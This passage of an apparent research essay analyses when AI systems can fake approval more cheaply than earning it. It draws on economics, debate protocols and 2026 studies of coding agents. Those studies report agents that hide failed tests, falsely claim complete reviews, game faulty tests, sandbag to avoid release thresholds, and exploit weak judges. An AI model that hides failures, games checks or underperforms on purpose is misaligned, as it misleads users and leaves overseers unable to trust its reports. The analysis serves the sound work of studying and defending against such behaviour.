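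Partial checks don't always fail. Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986) began a line of research on people who can tell some lies but not others. Strausz's *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (2017) restates one of their examples, which also applies to reports.

Suppose that a poor report can pass for a fair one, and a fair report can pass for an excellent one, but a poor report can't pass for an excellent one. The evaluator wants to approve fair and excellent reports. If it approves every report presented as fair, poor ones get through. If it approves only reports presented as excellent, it makes the right decisions, but writers must exaggerate to get fair reports approved. Strausz shows that the evaluator can avoid requiring this exaggeration by separating the claim from the evidence. A writer can then admit that a report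 is fair while supplying evidence that no poor report could match.

If everyone wants approval, checking part of a claim is enough when all acceptable work can include evidence that unacceptable work can't. For example, substituting a solution back into an equation shows whether it is correct. A list of real references doesn't show that a literature review is acceptable, because a biased review can have one too.

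Evaluators often lack decisive evidence and have time to check only one aspect of the work. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, prove a limit on how accurate they can be. Suppose that work has two parts and deserves approval only if both are sound. Under any rule that checks only one part, three probabilities add up to at least 1: the chance of rejecting fully sound work, the chance of approving work in which only part A is sound, and the chance of approving work in which only part B is sound. An evaluator that always checks part A approves all work in which only part A is sound. Checking either part with equal probability catches half of the work with one faulty part, whichever part it is, which spreads the errors without reducing their total.

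Partial checks work better if strength in one part can make up for weakness in the other. Suppose each part scores between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely, and the evaluator wants to approve work that totals at least 1. Checking part A alone leads to a wrong decision 25% of the time. Asking the author to show one part that scores at least two-thirds reduces this to 17%, the lowest rate any rule can achieve.

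In these examples, somebody caught in a false claim loses only the approval. A further penalty makes random checks a much stronger deterrent. If a system fakes one part of a ten-part piece of work, checking one part at random catches the fake one time in ten, just above the one in 11 needed to deter faking under Steinhardt's ratings. This works only if the evaluator gives the whole work the lowest rating when it finds the fake, and the system can't predict which part the evaluator will check. If the system loses only the marks for the faked part, as in most rubrics, the deterrent largely disappears.

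One check can sometimes reveal everything. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) gives an example in which a firm can test a job candidate in either maths or coding, and the candidate wants to appear as skilled as possible overall. The firm asks what share of their total skill is in maths, and uses the answer as the probability of giving the maths test.

A candidate has 6 points of skill in maths and 3 in coding. If the candidate truthfully says that two-thirds of their skill is in maths, either test leads the firm to the correct total of 9. If the candidate claims to be equally good at both, the firm infers a total of 12 after a maths test and 6 after a coding test. Each test is given half the time, so the firm's average estimate is still 9 and the candidate gains nothing by lying.

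This works if the candidate's payoff adds the skills together, or if each skill counts for less when the other is high, but it fails if the skills reinforce each other. If pay were the product of the two scores, the honest candidate would get 18, while the one who claimed equal skills would average 22.5. Carroll and Egorov prove that in such cases no scheme with a single check can fully reveal the candidate's skills.

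A mathematical proof is an extreme case of parts that reinforce each other, since one false step can ruin the rest. A list of separate facts is closer to the additive case, so spot checks suit it better. Even then, the scheme works only if the candidate can't fake the test and knows their own skills, and a language model may be unable to identify which parts of its answer are weak.

### Changing the checklist during training

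In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from fixing on particular criteria by randomly removing some of each rubric's criteria at every training step. A stock phrase that satisfied one criterion then earned a reward only when that criterion was in use. All the answers to a question at a given step were scored on the same criteria, so their scores remained comparable.

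They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, grade the models' answers to new questions. The table shows the stronger judge's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Parameters | Field | No dropout | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
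| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in almost every case and barely changed the reward in training, but it only slowed the damage. Without dropout, the largest model's science score peaked at 67.5 around step 200 and then fell by about 21 points. With dropout removing half the criteria, the score peaked at 69.8 and then fell by about 16. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have given a much better result than training past it with dropout, so dropout is most useful when developers don't know when to stop.

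Removing 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly worse result than removing none, perhaps because too few remained to cover the important aspects of an answer. An existing method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate good answers from bad ones, also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Yang and colleagues suggest that this method concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to game.

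Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them independently. If three criteria check for nearly the same thing and each is removed independently half the time, all three are gone at once only 12.5% of the time. The rest of the time, a trick that satisfies all three still earns some credit.

Economists have studied a similar idea for employees. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) show that hiding which of two tasks will earn more can lead a risk-averse employee to balance the two, though it also exposes the employee to more risk. Dropout probably doesn't work this way. This kind of training optimizes for average reward, and Yang and colleagues show that dropout changes only the scale of the average comparison between answers. It mainly adds noise, especially for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion.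 Dropout also doesn't work as a random audit, because a trick that fools the verifier isn't penalized when its criterion is absent.

Dropout also cannot reward concision if no criterion mentions it, so other methods change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights them as the model makes mistakes. Xia and colleagues use overall preferences between answers to find dimensions the rubric is missing. They report that this generally produces better answers in chat, science and medicine than training on a single reward. Overall preferences can reveal problems that nobody thought to list, but they also bring back the evaluator's bias toward polished answers.

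## Leaving out flaws

An evaluator that checks only part of a piece of work has to rely on the system's own report for the rest. The system can fake approval by leaving out a flaw it has detected, which requires no false statements and may take less effort than any other method.

### Why omission costs so little

Suppose a coding agent runs 20 tests and one fails. The agent could lie about the failure, but it would have to report that all 20 tests passed and perhaps supply a matching log. It could instead omit the failure by describing the new feature, listing the files it changed and stopping there. It would then have nothing to invent and no false claim that its later statements could contradict (the next section covers the burden of keeping lies consistent). Omission works in fewer cases than lying, though. It can hide a failed test that nobody asked about, but a client who ordered a chart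 will notice if it is missing.

An evaluator who finds the failure later also has less reason to be harsh, because a missing test result could be an oversight, while a false one looks deliberate. We can calculate how much this leniency matters with the break-even formula. Suppose a report that admits the flaw gets 4 out of 7, and one that hides it gets 6 if nobody notices. The rating for honest work, h, is now the rating for admitting the flaw, which is 4.

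| How the system hides the flaw | Rating if the evaluator finds it (c) | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Denies it | 1 | 60% |
| Leaves it out, and the evaluator is suspicious | 3 | 33% |
| Leaves it out, and the evaluator assumes an oversight | 4 | 0% |

An evaluator that finds half of all hidden flaws would deter the denial but not either kind of omission. In the last row, a discovered omission scores the same as an honest admission, so the system loses nothing by omitting the flaw. The evaluator could change this without accusing anyone of dishonesty by raising the rating for an admitted flaw to 5 and leaving the rating for a discovered one at 4. Omission would then have to succeed half the time to match the score for admission on average.

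### When silence gives the worker away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that silence may not work at all against a sceptical evaluator. In their models, someone who knows the quality of a product can prove it or say nothing, but cannot lie.

Suppose a worker's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the evaluator rated silent workers at the average of 0.5, every worker above 0.5 would get a higher rating by disclosing. The remaining silent workers would average only 0.25. Once the evaluator lowered its rating of silent workers to 0.25, those between 0.25 and 0.5 would disclose too. This continues until only the worst possible worker has no reason to disclose. Workers disclose because the evaluator treats silence as bad news, so it doesn't need to detect what they leave out.

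Ronald Dye replied in 1985 that silence can survive if the evaluator can't tell whether the worker knew the quality. Some silent workers then have nothing to disclose, and workers with bad news can hide among them. Let q be the chance that a worker is informed. Informed workers stay silent if their quality is below some level t, which must equal the average quality of everyone who is silent:

t = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + q × t × (t / 2)] / [(1 − q) + q × t].

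The first term on top is for uninformed workers, who average 0.5. The other is for informed workers below t, who average half of t. The solution is

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Chance that a worker is informed (q) | Informed workers stay silent below (t) | Share of silent workers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Greater capability could therefore encourage disclosure. When a system notices more of its own mistakes, its silence is less likely to come from ignorance, and an evaluator that knows this will rate silence lower. But the evaluator needs an up-to-date estimate of how often workers are informed. If it assumes they are informed half the time when the true figure is 90%, it will rate silent work at 0.41, although that work averages 0.27. An outdated reward model could make this mistake.

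An AI system can also lie, which these models rule out, by writing "no known problems" when it knows of some. It can then no longer pass off the omission as innocent, and it risks the heavier penalty for lying. Evaluators can make the system choose between admitting a flaw and lying about it by requiring every report to state which tests failed.

### Training against a rater who cannot see everything

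Lang and colleagues show how the rater's suspicion affects what an AI system learns. In their installation example, a working driver is worth 1 point to the user. A second program is worth 10 points if its installation succeeds and −5 if it fails. If the assistant discards the error messages from a failure, the user would value the outcome at −5 − r, where r measures how much the user minds the concealment.

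When the log contains no message about the second program, the rater sees two possible explanations. There is a chance s that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise the assistant never tried. The rater therefore values the silent log at 1 − s × (5 + r), compared with −4 for a log that shows the failure. Training favours hiding when

s < 5 / (5 + r).

If the user doesn't mind concealment itself, r is zero and the assistant benefits from hiding a failure unless the rater is certain that one occurred. If r is 5, hiding it helps only while the rater's suspicion is below 50%. As in Dye's model, the assistant benefits when its silence could have an innocent explanation.

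Greater suspicion creates a different problem. If the second installation has less than one chance in three of working, the user would prefer the assistant to skip it. But a very suspicious rater takes a log with no output from the installation as a sign of a hidden failure. Training then favours attempting the installation and letting the error show, even though this is worse for the user. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the opposite problem, hiding the errors, deceptive inflation.

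They also show that a rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaved, and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, would value its behaviour correctly on average, but they consider such a rater unrealistic. In four small simulations, they instead told the learning algorithm what the rater could not see and what the rater believed. The assistant then learned the best behaviour in three cases, one of them by luck. In the fourth, it kept hiding errors because the ratings did not contain enough information to rule that behaviour out.

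### One user's account of Claude

Ryan Greenblatt's account of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Redwood Research published in April 2026, describes many omissions by the models. In one case, he asked a model to set up some computers with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported only that the task was done. When Greenblatt found that the machines didn't work and asked about it, the model knew about the failure. In another case, a model wrote questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but included the answer to one of the steps in the question. It showed a neat sample without mentioning the problem, then identified it as soon as he asked whether there were any issues.

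Greenblatt found that models usually answered honestly when he asked whether they had followed all the instructions. He had not seen Anthropic's models lie directly and with obvious intent. The nearest exception involved a check he had set up that let a model stop only after it wrote a sentence confirming that it had finished everything. Models sometimes wrote the sentence without having finished.

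This pattern fits the calculation above, since a model that is asked directly must either admit the flaw or lie. But an honest answer doesn't prove that the model had been hiding something, because the question may have prompted it to look at its work again. Greenblatt was unsure to what extent many of his examples showed bad motives rather than limited ability. His tentative explanation was that training on tasks that are hard to check had rewarded models for skipping the parts where failure would be obvious and not mentioning that they had done so.

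Separate AI reviewers helped, but the write-ups sometimes misled them too. Reviewers occasionally missed the kind of cheating Greenblatt had told them to look for. Runs that cheated and overstated their results could also look better to reviewers than runs that had made more progress. His combination of instructions and reviews, tailored to the problem, resolved about 80% of one aspect of it and about 50% of another.

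Greenblatt often left agents to work alone on very large projects, and he expected these problems to be much less common in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. Both forecasts were for tasks as hard for future models as his were for these. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it.

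### Reports by later coding agents

Evidence from later in 2026 shows the problem extends well beyond one user. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Tosato (2026) asked 12 coding agents to review sets of files and compared their final reports with the record of what they had opened. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap, so just over half of all runs ended in a misleading report. Across models, the share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% to 96%.

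Some of these reports were lies rather than omissions, at least in form. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, a summary of the same project, note that agents often claimed to have read everything. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed about 1.8 times as many planted defects as those that read every file. Anyone with the record of an agent's actions can see which files it opened, which removes the uncertainty that protects silence in Dye's model, but that uncertainty remains for a user who reads only the final report.

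Serious cases seem much rarer in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. In one, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that kept failing. It mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning, but in its summary it marked the conversion as complete with a tick. The 2% figure counts only severe cases, whereas Tosato's study counted even a single undisclosed unread file, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure how much safer ordinary use is.

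*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Dongmei Zhang, 2026) examined real conversations in which agents later admitted that a report had been wrong. Overstated success was the most common problem. Sorting out such a report took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded response and running time. The sample excludes failures that no agent admitted, so it provides little evidence of how often omissions succeed.

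Newer models may also not always be better. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a news report that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to conceal failures in its coding work. This evidence is weak because it is second-hand and does not identify the comparison model.

### Cheating with and without an explanation

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* describes an October 2026 experiment that separated cheating from failing to report it. Five models each attempted 20 small programming tasks under six conditions, for 600 episodes in all. Every task had one test that contradicted the written specification, so no correct program could pass all five tests. The models were told to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

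Three of the models cheated, in 264 episodes altogether. Two AI judges agreed that the report clearly explained the conflict in only 72 of these, or 27%. The models' reasoning had recognised the conflict in 95% of the 264 episodes.

Many other reports only partly disclosed a flaw. In one task, a faulty test expected 100°C to convert to 210°F instead of 212°F. GPT-5.6 Sol made its program return 210, described this as a "calibration expectation" of the tests, and reported that all five tests passed. Each part of that report is defensible, but a busy reader would not learn that the program gives a wrong temperature.

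The researchers later ran two more models, which appear in the last two rows of the table.

| Model | Cheated (of 120) | Clearly explained the conflict | Recognised the conflict but did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 | 32 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 98 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 | 0 |

Kimi K3 cheated as often as Qwen3.7-Plus but usually explained what it had done and asked for the test to be corrected. The two Claude models, which never cheated, reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 episodes. Models that cheat therefore don't always hide it, and how often they do differs greatly between models. The judgements about disclosure are weaker evidence because the researchers planned them only after reading the transcripts and no person checked them. One of the judges was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, though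 it did not see which model had written each report.

### Making it pay to admit a failure

The cheating stopped when the researchers told all seven models that the specification took priority, and that leaving the faulty test failing and reporting the conflict was acceptable. The models reported the conflict in 279 of 280 further episodes and cheated in none. The addition both settled which instruction took priority and removed the apparent penalty for reporting the conflict, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

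Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested something closer to the second change alone. In their data-entry task, models could invent an answer for a job whose file was empty. When models were instructed to skip any job they couldn't solve, the rate of invented answers they didn't flag fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. A similar option worked less well in programming tasks with an incorrect test, where models could still pass by writing code to fit the test.

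Instructions like these depend on somebody foreseeing the problem. Since 2025, researchers have also tried training models to report their own failures. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. After doing the task, the model writes a separate "confession" that lists what a good answer should have done and whether its answer did it. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the task.

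Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn this second reward, even if the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so trickery earns more reward on average. When the model is then asked to confess, a denial might also fool the judge half the time. But an honest confession can identify the trick, and the judge can check one specific admission far more easily than it can search a whole program for faults. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than denying.

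One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge caught fewer of the wrong answers as training went on. The same judge graded the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

In a later training run, models that had misbehaved became more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure instead of saying they were unsure whether it had happened. This could be because they examined their work more thoroughly, not because they had become less inclined to hide things. After all, Greenblatt's models usually admitted failures when he asked, even without such training.

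The method works by not penalizing a model for what it admits, which limits how developers can use confessions. A model that cheats and confesses keeps the reward for cheating, so confessing doesn't discourage cheating. If developers used confessions to reduce the original reward, they would discourage cheating but give the model a reason to leave it out of the confession.

Barak and colleagues warn that, in a confession, a model may answer honestly about what the developers ask but never mention a problem the developers didn't think of. In one test, a model had a reason to answer badly on purpose, because its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. Training appeared to make its confessions worse in this test. In most cases counted as failures, the model admitted that its answers were wrong but not that it had been trying to stay below the limit.

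## The cost of keeping a false account consistent

A system that falsely claims every test passed has to keep that claim consistent with the log and its later answers, which an omission doesn't require. An honest report takes no such work, because the tests, the log and the program already agree. This suggests that earning approval could still take less work than faking it even for a very capable system, at least where evaluators check facts against each other.

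*Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a well-known version of the argument. A liar shows a geologist a pebble and says it came from a certain beach. The geologist may see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock, and the liar doesn't know enough geology to guess what might expose the lie. In another example, a person who invents a business trip has to invent a secret client to explain why they can't discuss it. When the listener offers to phone the boss, the liar has to add that the boss is out.

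Yudkowsky accepted that many lies succeed, and claimed only that lying is riskier than liars tend to think. One commenter replied that people rarely bother to check, so even blatant lies work on them. Another pointed out that if an AI system falsely denied having a dangerous goal, no outside fact might contradict it until it acted. The pebble example was also weak. In a follow-up, *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky reports hearing from a geologist that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so a lie about whether a pebble came from a driveway or a beach would be safe.

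### How many checks it takes

Suppose that each check exposes a fake with probability d, and that the checks are independent. The chance that a fake survives n checks is

(1 − d)^n.

If d, the chance that a check catches a fake, is 5%, a fake survives one check 95% of the time and two checks 90% of the time. The break-even rate in Steinhardt's example is 91%, so with two checks faking is no longer worthwhile. After 45 checks, about 10% of fakes survive.

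Evaluators need more checks when honest work gets poor ratings, as it may on hard tasks.

| Average rating for honest work | Break-even success rate | Checks needed if each exposes 5% of fakes | Checks needed if each exposes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91% | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 55% | 12 | 61 |
| 3 | 36% | 20 | 101 |
| 2 | 18% | 34 | 170 |

Honest reports also contain mistakes. If each check wrongly faults 1% of honest reports, and a faulted report gets the lowest rating, the case in the first row requires three checks instead of two. With 45 checks, evaluators would still easily deter faking, but they would also give 36% of honest reports the lowest rating.

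The calculation fails if the checks share a blind spot. Suppose that 92% of fakes are undetectable by any of the checks, and that each check exposes 62.5% of the rest. One check still exposes 5% of all fakes, but two expose only about 7%. No number of checks can expose more than 8%, so faking is always worthwhile for the system. Ten AI reviewers built from the same model could be close to this case.

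An evaluator who rates an answer and moves on checks it only once. A false claim then has to be consistent with the rest of that answer, but not with anything the system says later.

Comparing records also helps little if the system wrote all of them. A coding agent may write the program, the tests and the summary, and can make them agree. *The inconsistent suspect* (Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag) distinguishes consistency within a statement, between statements, between members of a group, and between a statement and other evidence. Liars can prepare for the first three. *Partners in crime* (Granhag, Stromwall and Jonsson, 2003) reports an experiment with 20 pairs of people, in which pairs with an invented alibi agreed with each other more than pairs telling the truth. The false reviews that Tosato studied failed the fourth test because a separate record showed which files the agents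 had opened.

### What lying costs people

Psychologists have studied whether lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. A liar has to invent a story, remember what really happened, avoid revealing it, and watch whether the listener believes the lie. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 studies in which 3,307 participants answered questions on a computer. Participants took longer to lie than to tell the truth by about one standard deviation, a large effect.

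Two older reviews of interview studies had found almost no difference in response time (0.02 and 0.13 standard deviations). Suchotzki and colleagues suggest that researchers in these studies measured time too crudely, often with stopwatches, and didn't tell participants to answer quickly. That may be right, but an evaluator reading a report has even less evidence than an interviewer with a stopwatch. Lying probably also gets easier with practice.

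If lying takes mental effort, an added mental burden should make it harder still. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) tested this using 21 studies with 792 participants, who faced burdens such as remembering a string of letters or answering in a foreign language. The burden slowed truthful answers from an average of 1,019 milliseconds to 1,054, while lies took about as long as before (1,205 milliseconds without the burden and 1,201 with it), so the gap between them shrank. Only two of the 21 studies found the predicted increase in the gap.

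Researchers also disagree about whether these ideas help to catch liars. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) reported 71% accuracy for techniques that included imposing mental burdens and asking unexpected questions. Critics re-analysed the data and argued that unreliable measurements had inflated the result. *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (2023) found limitations in seven of the reasons usually given for expecting mental burdens to expose lies.

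Researchers had also instructed people to tell many of the laboratory lies. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) reports that when a lie would benefit people, their intuitive response was to tell the truth in some studies and to lie in others.

The human findings are a poor guide to language models. A model does about the same amount of computation for each word whether the word is true or false, so it has no direct equivalent of a slow answer. It can also reread everything it has said in a conversation, so it has much less to remember. But separate copies of a model don't share a memory unless they leave each other notes, which an evaluator may find.

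### Whether the cost falls with capability

A more capable system contradicts itself less often, so d falls, but it also takes on longer tasks, which leave more records to compare, so n may rise. When d is small, a fake's chance of survival depends mostly on n × d, so it stays about the same if a system halves its slips per record but produces twice as many records. With Steinhardt's ratings, faking stops being worthwhile when n × d reaches about 0.095.

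If each record exposes 1% of fakes, faking is worthwhile with up to nine records, and at 0.1% it is worthwhile with up to 95. But n counts only the records that somebody compares. A week-long project may produce thousands of files, and if the client reads only the summary, the system has no reason to keep those files consistent with it.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) tested whether deceptive answers take more reasoning and are less stable than honest ones. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. For example, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to recommend the honest or the deceptive option, either at once or after reasoning. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and six small and medium-sized open models.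 They told the open models to reason for between one and 64 sentences.

When models answered at once, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, though less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made them more honest. Longer reasoning generally increased this effect in the open models but made almost no difference in Gemini. The models therefore did not need extra reasoning to deceive. By contrast, people in some experiments were more honest under time pressure.

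Yuan and colleagues then reworded the dilemmas, sampled new answers, and added random noise to the models' internal activity. All three changes reversed deceptive recommendations much more often than honest ones. Some of this difference would appear even if deception were no more fragile than honesty. If a model answered at random, with an 80% chance of choosing honesty each time, a new sample would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and 20% of its honest ones.

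Another test avoids part of this problem. The researchers took two dilemmas on which a model had given the same kind of answer, and gradually blended its internal state for one into its state for the other. Gemma 3 12B kept its answer throughout for all 192 honest pairs, but for only 161 of 192 deceptive pairs. Qwen 3 4B kept its answer for every pair, honest or deceptive, and a small difference appeared only when the researchers added noise. Deceptive answers may therefore be less stable, but the size of the difference depends on the model.

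Deceptive decisions were harder to predict from a model's reasoning than honest ones. The researchers gave Gemini another model's reasoning without the final decision and had it predict the recommendation. Gemini was right in about 97% of the cases that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception, which is close to guessing. The reasoning often read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

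None of these models had to keep up a lie of its own, so the experiment is better evidence of their inclinations than of how hard it is to stay consistent. Greenblatt's direct questions come closer to testing that difficulty, but the models he used mostly admitted their failures instead of defending a false impression. A model that had learned to defend one might do much better. However, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue less persuasively for claims they don't believe, which would put a faking model at a disadvantage even when nobody catches a contradiction.

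### Debate as a way to raise the cost

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a second AI system look for contradictions in the first one's account. The two systems answer a question and then take turns arguing, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each system does best by telling the truth, because its opponent gains by exposing any falsehood.

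One example shows how a judge could check a claim that would take far too long to check directly. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below 1,024, and also how many there are below 512. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can easily test whether it is prime. To defend the false total, Alice has to tell a new lie in every round.

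Irving and colleagues also ran the handwritten-digit experiment that the 12 models mentioned earlier tried to reproduce. They compared liars that had to name a false digit at the start with liars that could change their story during the game.

| Pixels shown to the judge | Honest side wins if the liar can change its story | Honest side wins if the liar must commit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.7% | 85.2% |
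| 6 | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The liar did worse when it had to commit to an answer, even though it could try all nine false digits and needed only one to work. This is good evidence that having to stay consistent can make lying harder, although the judge was a simple image classifier and the debaters didn't argue in words. The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not point to the empty space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

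Debate also depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues worried that people might reject a sound refutation of something they already believed. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a set of equations with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy, where a compelling lie may beat the right answer.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters often made vague statements and decided later what they had meant. To deal with this, the researchers imagined saving a copy of a debater whenever it made a statement. The opponent can question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. A liar then has to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. With AI systems, developers could actually save such copies, which would give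 evaluators a way to test a worker that wrote all its own records.

But the experiments also revealed a kind of false argument that this does not expose. For example, quick tests show that RSA-2048, a very large number, has factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has none because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but neither debater knows which. If they divide the ranges further, nearly every range they look at contains no factor.

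Cross-examination doesn't help here, because the dishonest debater has no false details to keep consistent. It can answer almost every question truthfully. Neither debater knows which step is false, so the honest one can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic could say the same about a long argument that was correct, and the judge would find it hard to tell the flawed argument from the correct one.

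Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might see through the factoring example. They were more concerned that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. To build one, they pick supporting claims that would probably be true if the answer were right, but would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After many such claims, a wrong answer rests on several false ones that nobody can identify.

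Random checks could still deter faking if evaluators gave a caught fake the lowest rating. In an argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 91 steps at random would find the flaw just over one time in 11, which is enough to deter faking under Steinhardt's ratings. With a million steps, the same chance of finding the flaw would take about 91,000 checks.

### Putting the burden on the side making the claim

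In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the critic's task. Alice still divides a claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the critic, now gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they continue with that claim. A human judge settles the final, simplest question. Alice gains only if she can tell where Bob is wrong and in which direction.

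Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of them is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by at most one point. Alice gains very little from an argument with a hidden flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can match Alice on average using somewhat more computation than she does, even if he can't solve the smaller problems. They also prove that an honest Alice can win if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of those positive studies, so ρ is 4.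 For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to fail.

An honest system loses if it can't find a stable argument. The protocol therefore stops the false argument from winning, but also rejects some true ones, including long chains of delicate reasoning. In training, doubt about such arguments leads to low approval for honest work that relies on them, but it also keeps a fake from getting a high rating.

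The guarantees are also far from practical. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4 and a depth of five, that is 1/4,096, which noise in real training could easily hide. The bound on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra part per round. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

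A system may still mislead the judge about something else in a debate that reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse an earlier protocol in which a debater reports a probability in each round and the judge tolerates small errors. A debater could report 51% instead of 50% whenever that suited some other purpose. Such errors rarely affect who wins, but the total information they carry about a hidden matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The debater could get a similar effect without any error by choosing which true claims to present, and it would need no false story to support those claims or the omissions.

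Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that go in the same direction over many rounds. One extra percentage point looks like noise, but not if it appears 50 times in a row. This check makes a steady bias harder to hide, but it gives the judge more work and does not restrict which true claims a debater chooses.

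## What makes a strategy easy for a neural network to learn

A neural network in training produces attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The network doesn't have to weigh effort, penalties or the difficulty of keeping a story straight, as a calculating agent would before choosing a strategy. A strategy is easy for a network to learn if training reaches it quickly. That depends on how often the network already tries the strategy, how much more reward the strategy earns than the alternatives, how many tasks it works on, and how small a change to the network would produce it.

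### Two competing strategies

Suppose a model either fakes or works honestly, and p is the share of its attempts that are fakes. The odds of faking are then p/(1 − p). In the simplest model of training, the logarithm of these odds grows at a steady rate A, the extra reward that faking earns on average:

log-odds after time t = log-odds at the start + A × t.

Let A be 0.5, the gap between an uncaught fake and honest work in Steinhardt's example. If 0.1% of attempts are fakes at the start, the log-odds begin at −6.9. They reach zero, when half of all attempts are fakes, after 6.9/0.5 ≈ 14 units of time. If fakes start out a thousand times rarer, at one attempt in a million, the log-odds begin at −13.8 and the same change takes about 28 units, only twice as long.

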